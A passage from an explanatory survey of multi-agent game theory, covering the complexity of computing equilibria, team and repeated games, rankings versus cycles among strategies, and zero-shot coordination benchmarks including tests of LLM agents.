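| $190 | 50% | −$45 | $95 |
| $210 | 25% | $22.50 | $52.50 |
| $300 | 25% | $0 | $75 |

An opponent who knows this can bet $190 with the strong hand and $210 as a bluff, and gain both times. Neither gain is possible with the two bet sizes the program prepared for. The program can safely limit its own bets to a few sizes, at the cost of some missed profit, but it needs a sound response to every bet the opponent can make. Brown and Sandholm solve a new subgame that contains the opponent's actual bet instead of rounding it.

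Grids become impractical when an action has many components. Even three levels for each of the footballers' 56 joint torques would give $3^{56}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{26}$.

One can also discretise strategies. The Diplomacy meta-game reduces all possible ways of playing to 21 programs, so its equilibrium has no guarantee against any other program. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a neural-network version of double oracle that Gemp and colleagues describe, extends such a list one trained network at a time. If the new network beats the equilibrium among the listed policies, the list was missing a policy that matters. A failure to beat it is inconclusive, because training may have missed a policy that would.

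## What can be computed when dimensions are combined

A single label rarely determines how hard a game is to solve. The best-known guarantee in game theory holds only when a game has both two players and zero-sum payoffs. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the game's description. They usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube.

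### Two players with opposite payoffs

By the minimax theorem, each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that secures the value of the game. Linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find that strategy. Take the version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever anyone plays scissors. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ has to maximise $v$ subject to

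$$\begin{aligned} p - 2s &\geq v && \text{(opponent plays rock)}\\ 2s - r &\geq v && \text{(opponent plays paper)}\\ 2r - 2p &\geq v && \text{(opponent plays scissors)} \end{aligned}$$

with $r + p + s = 1$ and no negative probabilities. Here $v$ is the average payoff that the player secures. One constraint per opposing action is enough, because an opponent who knows the probabilities can do no better by randomising than by choosing the best single reply. The solution is the 40-40-20 mix from earlier, with $v = 0$.

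Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria of a game with value $V$. Strategy $x$ guarantees the first player at least $V$, and $y'$ limits the first player to at most $V$, so $x$ against $y'$ gives exactly $V$ and neither player can improve on it. The players therefore don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, as they do in Chicken, where both drivers go straight and crash if each plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer.

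*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists several conditions under which the guarantee still holds with hidden information and longer play. If both players have perfect recall, a linear program about as large as the game tree is enough. If a player can forget, even deciding whether that player can secure a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For games with changing states that everyone sees, one can start with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly recompute all the values. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 4,600 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

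### General payoffs

With general payoffs, each action in an equilibrium must either have zero probability or be a best reply. If we know which actions each player uses in a two-player game, finding the probabilities is a linear problem again. Otherwise, a game with 21 actions per player has about $2^{42}$, or 4.4 trillion, possible combinations of used actions to consider. Better algorithms exist than checking every combination, but nobody knows one that is fast on every game.

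Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explain why this problem needed its own theory of difficulty. The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete, and such proofs rely on the possibility that no solution exists. A Nash equilibrium always exists. The class PPAD collects problems whose solutions are guaranteed by one particular argument, which this puzzle captures:

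1. There is a huge network of one-way links, in which every point has at most one link in and at most one link out.
2. A small program computes the neighbours of any point.
3. One known point has a link out but none in, so it is the start of a path.
4. The path must end somewhere. Find its end, or an end of any other path.

If each point has a 100-bit label, there can be about $10^{30}$ points, and following the path may take nearly that many steps. This puzzle is called End of the Line, and problems exactly as hard as it are called PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, since PPAD problems could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

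The difficulty also depends on which solution is sought. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for two players. But if one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds, the best commitment can be found in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each possible response. With a third player, finding the best commitment is also NP-hard.

### A dummy player makes any game zero-sum

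The dummy player mentioned earlier, whose payoff offsets the total of the others, can make any two-player game zero-sum. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3, −6 | 0, 5, −5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0, −5 | 1, 1, −2 |

The dummy has nothing to decide, and A and B have the same choices and payoffs as before, so every equilibrium of the new game is an equilibrium of the old one. An algorithm that could solve all three-player zero-sum games would also solve all two-player games, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve. With more than two players, knowing that a game is zero-sum is therefore not enough to judge how hard it is to solve.

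An extra condition can restore the guarantee. Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis showed in 2011 that zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, can be solved in polynomial time with any number of players. The dummy trick usually breaks this condition. To meet it, the dummy's payoff would have to be the sum of one number that depends on A's action and another that depends on B's. The payoffs on the two diagonals of a two-by-two table would then have the same sum, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the sums are −8 and −10.

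### Teams

Like the easy case, games between two teams have only two payoff functions, one the negative of the other, but their equilibria can give a team different payoffs. In the football example, two teammates try to run to the same side without the defender guessing it. In one equilibrium, all three players randomise evenly and the team succeeds a quarter of the time. In another, both teammates run left and the defender guesses left, so the team never succeeds. Neither teammate can improve on this by switching sides alone, because that only splits the pair.

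The equilibria therefore have different values, which is impossible with two players. The two sides' guarantees also differ. Teammates who randomise separately can guarantee themselves only a quarter, but the defender can only limit them to a half.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, settled the difficulty of games in which two teammates face one opponent. In June 2026 the same four researchers, Ioannis Anagnostides, Ioannis Panageas, Tuomas Sandholm and Jingming Yan, settled the case of two teams in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*:

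| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision at which it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | polynomial time | none, exact solutions are easy |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | exponentially fine |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | moderately fine |

CLS is a smaller class than PPAD. Its problems are also guaranteed to have a solution because some quantity can be improved step by step until no step helps. The last column matters more in practice. When a team faces a single opponent, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in which no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. Accuracy to two or three decimal places is therefore practical, and only high precision is not. With two players on each side, no such algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.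 It is not known how hard team games are when $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number such as 0.01.

Teammates who can secretly coordinate in a one-shot game can be treated as a single player, so linear programming can again solve the game. In games with several moves and private information, coordinating in advance doesn't make the problem easy, because teammates can't share what they learn during play.

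Self-play has a related weakness. If two identical teams start with the same strategy and follow the same deterministic learning rule, their strategies stay identical, so they can reach only a symmetric equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two teams of three players. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, no efficient learning rule of this kind can reach an equilibrium in every such game.

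### Shared payoffs and private observations

If all players in a cooperative game receive the same payoff and can see the payoff table, they only need to find the largest entry and agree on it. The problem is much harder when players have private observations. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a team with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even with two agents whose combined observations would reveal the state. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

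The difficulty comes from the number of possible plans, which grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. A three-step plan must specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ possible plans. A ten-step plan must cover 1,023 histories, which gives about $10^{308}$ plans per agent.

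A single agent with imperfect sensors has just as many plans, but it can summarise everything it has seen as a probability for each state and plan from those probabilities. Two agents with private observations cannot do this separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other has seen and will do in response. Planning for a single agent is still hard. It is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP.

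Unlike PPAD-completeness, this result rules out any polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best joint policy, whether or not P equals NP, because NEXP is known to contain problems that have no such algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by changing the game. If agents can share every observation immediately and without penalty, they can be treated as a single agent. If each agent fully observes its own part of the world, cannot affect the other's part, and is linked to the other only through the shared reward, the problem becomes NP-complete.

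### Repeated games with two players and with three

Repetition makes some equilibria easier to find. By the folk theorem, players can sustain many payoffs by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Littman and Stone used this result in 2005 to design a polynomial-time algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoff. The algorithm computes how severely each player can punish the other, which is a two-player zero-sum problem, and then searches for a schedule of play that gives both players more than they would get under punishment.

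With three players, two of them have to punish the third together. Like the football teammates, they need to coordinate without their victim predicting their moves. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that even approximating the harshest punishment is NP-hard for three players.

That alone would leave open whether some other method could find an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues ruled out such a method with a construction that adds a "kibitzer", an onlooker who gives advice, to any one-shot game. In each round, the kibitzer names a player and an alternative action. The player then pays the kibitzer the extra amount the alternative would have earned, or receives the difference if it would have earned less. All other payoffs are zero.

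Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a kibitzer and both cooperate. The kibitzer names A and suggests defecting, which would have earned 5 instead of 3, so A pays 2. If both defect, no advice is worth anything. The general argument has three steps:

1. In an equilibrium of the repeated game, nobody can average less than zero, because each player could get at least zero by playing a best reply in every round.
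2. The payoffs add up to zero, so everyone must average exactly zero.
3. The kibitzer would profit in any round in which the others were not playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They must therefore play one in every round.

Finding an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of the original two-player game. Borgs and colleagues also conclude that, in a repeated game with three or more players, using an efficient general-purpose learning algorithm is not always a best reply when everyone else does so.

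Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute its relevance. Borgs and colleagues let a deviating player perform unlimited computation, and their strategies could not store private information between rounds. Halpern and colleagues limit every player to polynomial-time computation and allow private memory. They also assume that secure public-key encryption exists. An approximate equilibrium is then easy to find:

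1. The players follow a fixed schedule.
2. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number.
3. They use that number to generate coordinated, apparently random moves, and punish the deviator with them.

The deviator sees every move but cannot decrypt the number in time to predict what comes next. Real players and programs have limited computing power, so this is the more realistic model of who could exploit a strategy. It is less convincing as a model of what agents do, because independent learners are unlikely to discover a cryptographic protocol made of game moves.

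### Coordinated play and changing states

The kibitzer can also be used to define coarse correlated equilibrium, which is much easier to compute. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to one action in advance. Equivalently, the kibitzer cannot profit from any piece of advice.

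In Chicken, a traffic light that picks one driver to go straight and the other to swerve gives each driver an average of 3 with the ranks used earlier, compared with 2.5 when both randomise separately. A driver who ignores the light and always goes straight or always swerves averages only 2.5, so both prefer to obey it. The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, four in this case, so a linear program can find one for any one-shot game with an explicit payoff table.

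Many researchers hoped that coarse correlated equilibria would also be a practical target for games with changing states. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that whether they are depends on how much of the game's history the policy can use. If the mediator's instructions depend only on the current state, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed error.

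Turn-taking explains part of this. If only one player acts in each state, there is nobody to coordinate with, so correlation doesn't help and the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Games with simultaneous moves can also be hard. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete in two-player games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects how the state changes, even with two actions per player.

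The problem is easy if the instructions can depend on the step number as well as the state, because backward induction then works, with one linear program for each state at each step. In an endless game with discounting, planning can stop once the remaining payoffs are negligible, which takes about 460 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ for an error of 1%. If the instructions can depend only on the state, the same policy applies at every step. Each state's value then depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the values, and backward induction has no last step to start from.

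Daskalakis and colleagues also gave a learning algorithm for players who don't know the rules of the game. It runs in polynomial time and finds a policy that can change with the time step. The amount of experience it needs no longer grows exponentially with the number of players. The players need a shared source of randomness to carry out the policy.

Memory also helps when two players repeatedly play a game with changing states. *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (de Cote and Littman, 2008) shows how to find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently by letting players remember deviations and punish them. Restricting agents to strategies that depend only on the current state, for simplicity, may therefore make an equilibrium harder to find.

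### Approximate equilibria

Most applications don't need an exact equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a simple procedure achieves $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for any two-player game. Player 1 starts with any action $i$, player 2 chooses a best reply $j$, and player 1 finds a best reply $k$ to $j$. Player 2 then plays $j$, while player 1 plays $i$ and $k$ with probability 0.5 each. Neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching, because player 1 plays a best reply to $j$ half the time, and $j$ is a best reply to the action player 1 plays the other half.

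*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have brought the error down to about 0.31. If the error $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as the game grows, for example as $1/n$ for $n$ actions, the problem is PPAD-complete. An arbitrarily small but fixed error, such as 0.01, falls between these cases.

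In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple algorithm for computing an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when the error $\varepsilon$ is fixed. If each player has $n$ actions, a sample of order $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ actions from each player's equilibrium strategy, all played equally often, is large enough to approximately preserve the payoffs. The algorithm can therefore find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium by trying all samples of this size, which takes time of order $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. This running time is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only slowly with $n$. The algorithm matters mainly in theory, since $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is already about 690 with 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

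Rubinstein (2017) gives evidence in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that no algorithm can do much better for a small enough fixed error. Golowich (2026) extends this to errors that shrink as the game grows in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, and finds that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon^2$ is also close to the best possible. Deng and colleagues show that more players make the problem harder. For any fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is some number of players at which it needs more than polynomial time. All three results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

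### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can choose true or false for $n$ variables so that a list of three-part conditions all hold. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is about

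$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to make the hypothesis false.

The PPAD-completeness proofs show, without assuming ETH, that finding an equilibrium is as hard as End of the Line. The belief that both problems are hard rests on the separate assumption that P and PPAD differ. The NEXP result needs no unproved assumption.

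ETH for PPAD, a different hypothesis with a similar name, is that End of the Line needs time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the programs that describe the network. The tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only such factors, so they do not contradict the hypothesis.

The tilde is essential. The statement "this point is the end of a path" can be written as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to that of the programs, so the new algorithm also speeds up End of the Line. A stricter hypothesis requiring $2^{cn}$ time would therefore have been refuted along with ETH. The hypothesis with the tilde is not refuted, so it still supports the bounds on approximate Nash equilibria from Rubinstein, Golowich, and Deng and colleagues.

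The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) did remove the support for some other bounds. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) showed that if ETH is true, it takes quasi-polynomial time to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Golowich's second result, a bound for cooperative games in which two players answer independent questions without communicating, also assumed ETH and appeared weeks before the refutation.

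The bounds may still hold without this support. The proofs translate 3-SAT problems into games and not the other way round, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not give a fast algorithm for these games. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are much slower than that.

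The Satisfiability Hypothesis is strong enough to recover most of the bound on high-payoff equilibria, with the exponent changing only slightly. Braverman and colleagues turn a 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables into a game of size $N$, where $\log N$ is about $\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that solves the game in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ would then solve 3-SAT in time of about $2^{n^{1-\delta/2}}$, which the hypothesis rules out.

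### Hard in theory and playable in practice

These hardness results concern the worst case. The proofs use elaborate games, often with small groups of players that act like the gates of a logical circuit, and typical games may be much easier to solve. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) cites a result by Imre Bárány and colleagues that two-player games with random payoffs usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions, so a search that starts with small sets of actions finds it quickly. Real games are not random either, but the result shows that PPAD-completeness does not make every game hard to solve.

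The best-known practical example is six-player poker, which belongs to a class of games where finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm nevertheless built a program, Pluribus, that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. This took eight days on one 64-core server. During play, it searched ahead from the current position, taking into account that each opponent might switch between several styles of play.

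In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a high win rate at this level. The result is consistent with the hardness theorems, because Pluribus didn't have to find an equilibrium to win. Nobody knows how close its strategy is to an equilibrium, and the convergence proof mentioned earlier doesn't cover six players. Even an exact equilibrium wouldn't have guaranteed a win, since the other five players might have been playing a different one.

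Pluribus's success may not carry over to every six-player game. Poker forbids collusion, and players often fold early, so many hands soon come down to two players. Alliances matter far more in Diplomacy. The match is evidence that a program can play one large multiplayer game extremely well, but the theorems concern methods that must work for all such games.

| Combination of labels | Task | Difficulty |
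|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, perfect recall | Nash equilibrium | polynomial in the size of the table or tree |
| Two players, general-sum, one-shot | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Two players, general-sum, one-shot | Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | NP-hard |
| Three players, zero-sum, one-shot | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Many players, zero-sum polymatrix | Nash equilibrium | polynomial |
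| Two teammates against one opponent, one-shot | Nash equilibrium | CLS-complete, but polynomial at moderate precision |
| Two teams of two, one-shot | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Shared payoffs, one-shot, known table | best joint action | polynomial |
| Shared payoffs, private observations, finite horizon | best joint policy | NEXP-complete |
| Two players, general-sum, repeated | Nash equilibrium | polynomial |
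| Three or more players, general-sum, repeated | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-hard, but an approximate one is easy if players have limited computing power and can use encryption |
| Any number of players, general-sum, one-shot, known table | coarse correlated equilibrium | polynomial |
| Two players, general-sum, changing states, no clock | coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-hard |
| Two players, general-sum, changing states, with a clock | approximate coarse correlated equilibrium | polynomial |

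## Differences between games that share every label

Rock-paper-scissors has the same label on every axis as "high number", a game in which two players each pick 1, 2 or 3 and the higher number wins. Both are one-shot, with simultaneous moves, opposite payoffs and three actions per player. But in high number, 3 never loses and 2 is better than 1, while in rock-paper-scissors every action loses to another, so no action is best.

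### Rankings and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate these two patterns. They write $\phi(v,w)$ for agent $v$'s advantage over agent $w$, for example its probability of winning minus one half. A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ such that

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

A game is *cyclic* if every agent's average advantage over all opponents is zero, so that wins against some are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

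Suppose program A beats B 85% of the time, B beats C 85% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Each program's rating is its average advantage (win rate minus 0.5) over the pool, counting 0 against itself. The ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Match | Advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B against C | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
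| C against A | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

The ratings alone predict that A beats C, which is wrong.

Self-play can return to earlier strategies when a game has cycles. An agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions in a transitive game, but it may lose to them in a cyclic one. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, where each agent is a point in a disc and the payoff to $v$ against $w$ is $\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. The best reply to a point on the edge is the edge point a quarter turn clockwise, so an agent that keeps playing best replies to itself returns to its starting point after four generations.

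The pattern also depends on which agents are in the pool. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proves that a disc game is fully cyclic if the centre of the disc lies inside the shape that the agents' points span, and fully transitive if it lies outside. For example, three agents in the same quarter of the disc have a clear ranking, while three spaced evenly around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A tournament may therefore produce a clear ranking only because it lacks an agent that would complete a cycle.

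### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy typically combine rankings and cycles in a similar way. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill, the game looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the top, where style matters little, and at the bottom, where few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles.

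"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like Go contain very long cycles of strategies. Each player can use the early moves to send the other a number, by placing stones on its own half of the board in a particular order. Both players then use the two numbers to look up the winner in a fixed table, and the loser resigns. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that such cycles interfere with training.

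To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game. Most were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. The researchers worked out the results of every pairing and then computed an equilibrium. They set aside the strategies it used as the top cluster and repeated this step with the rest. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, the largest clusters were at medium strength. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited resources among several contests, the clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger.

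They also simulated training with a population of fixed size, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. In most of the real games, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best ones. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, and no size was enough in the disc game.

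The exact shape of the spinning top is less certain. Tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies, so 1,000 agents are a tiny sample, and including agents that try to lose makes a narrow bottom more likely. But the training results show that a method can work in one two-player zero-sum game and fail in another with the same labels.

### Two equally good conventions

In cooperative games the players may face several equally good equilibria and have to choose the same one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study this with the game Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob at no loss of reward by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 of their joint reward to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. Either player can also end the game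 for a small reward, 1 if Alice exits and 0.5 if Bob does.

| Alice's plan | Bob reads the light as Alice intends | Bob reads it the other way round |
|---|---|---|
| signal with the light | 10 | −10 |
| remove the wall | 5 | 5 |

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. Partners who have trained together can use the light and get 10. Strangers who each pick a convention at random average 0 with the light, so they do better to remove the wall and get 5. The best strategy depends on whether the players share a history, which none of the labels cover.

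*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that work well with partners they have never met. Their designers may agree on a general training method, but not on a strategy for the particular game. Researchers compare an agent's self-play score, which it gets with its training partner, with its cross-play score. For two separately trained pairs of policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

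$$\frac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and the superscripts show who plays which role.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. Their method uses the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. During training, other-play scrambles the partner's labels at random with a symmetry $\phi$ and looks for

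$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

In Cat & Dog, other-play swaps "on" and "off" for one player half the time. Signalling then earns an average reward of 0, so the agents learn to remove the wall. Hu and colleagues' example has ten levers. The two players are rewarded only if they pull the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, which a stranger would match only a ninth of the time. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because no other lever has the same reward.

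Hanabi has a maximum score of 25, and its symmetries are permutations of the card colours. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired them up.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| with an extra task: predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the problem is not visible in them. One of the standard agents used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another used it to mean "play your second card".

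These cross-play scores come from agents built with the same code, although independent developers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training 176 other-play policies with 22 variants of the code. Among the 11 variants whose agents played well with their training partners, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. This supports the usual practice of testing agents built with the same code, although they tested only one method in one game, a newer cooperative benchmark called Yokai.

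### Human partners, strangers and copies

An agent that does well in cross-play with other agents may not play well with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with each of two agents. The club members averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random seeds.

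The same issue arises in the cooking game Overcooked, which has no hidden information. Two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver as many dishes as they can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with each other but far worse with a program that imitated people.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced *fictitious co-play* to address this. The method trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of each at several points in training. A new agent then learns to play well with all of these copies, including the early, less skilled ones. In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

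A diverse training population may still not include anyone with a human partner's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every agent in the training population makes it. When a human partner tries to make tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent ruins the plan. The game is cooperative according to its score, but a person who dislikes onions has a different payoff function. People also follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found several among Overcooked players. Of the agents it tested, only the one trained on a varied set of conventions beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

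Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared methods for Hanabi using human-like partners. They trained these partners to imitate over 100,000 games between people, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The two-player results were:

| Agent | Average score with the human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Another human-like partner | 22.76 |
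| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Best response to a model of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

*Off-belief learning*, the most successful method that used no human data, trains an agent to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. Fictitious co-play did much worse than its success in Overcooked might suggest, but Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent. The partners are also programs, trained on games from one online community with its own conventions.

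An agent can coordinate well with a copy of itself by following a consistent habit, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Cat & Dog by always treating "on" as "cat". But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%. In the other games, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

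More capable models were not consistently better at this game. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played the best strategy for strangers, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Talk, commitments and roles

A single message before the game can add 5 points to the score in Cat & Dog. If Alice can say "on means cat", the pair can use the light and get 10 instead of removing the wall and getting 5. The same channel is useless in matching pennies, because any message that helps the sender would hurt a receiver who believed it.

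Hayler and colleagues tested a weaker form of prior agreement by giving all agents the same general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. Models playing Cat & Dog then consistently removed the wall. But in games where players could have formed a convention during play, the same instruction made them too cautious.

The ability to commit can change a game even more. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, if A visibly commits to cooperating, B defects and A gets 0. If A instead commits to copying whatever B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate. The outcome therefore depends on whether a player can commit only to an action or also to a rule.

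A contract can achieve the same result with payments. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2.5:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 2 would be enough. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives two standard conditions for such payments, and the contract meets both: following the intended strategy is in each player's interest, and the payments add up to zero. Someone still has to enforce the contract, as in the Gifting experiments described earlier.

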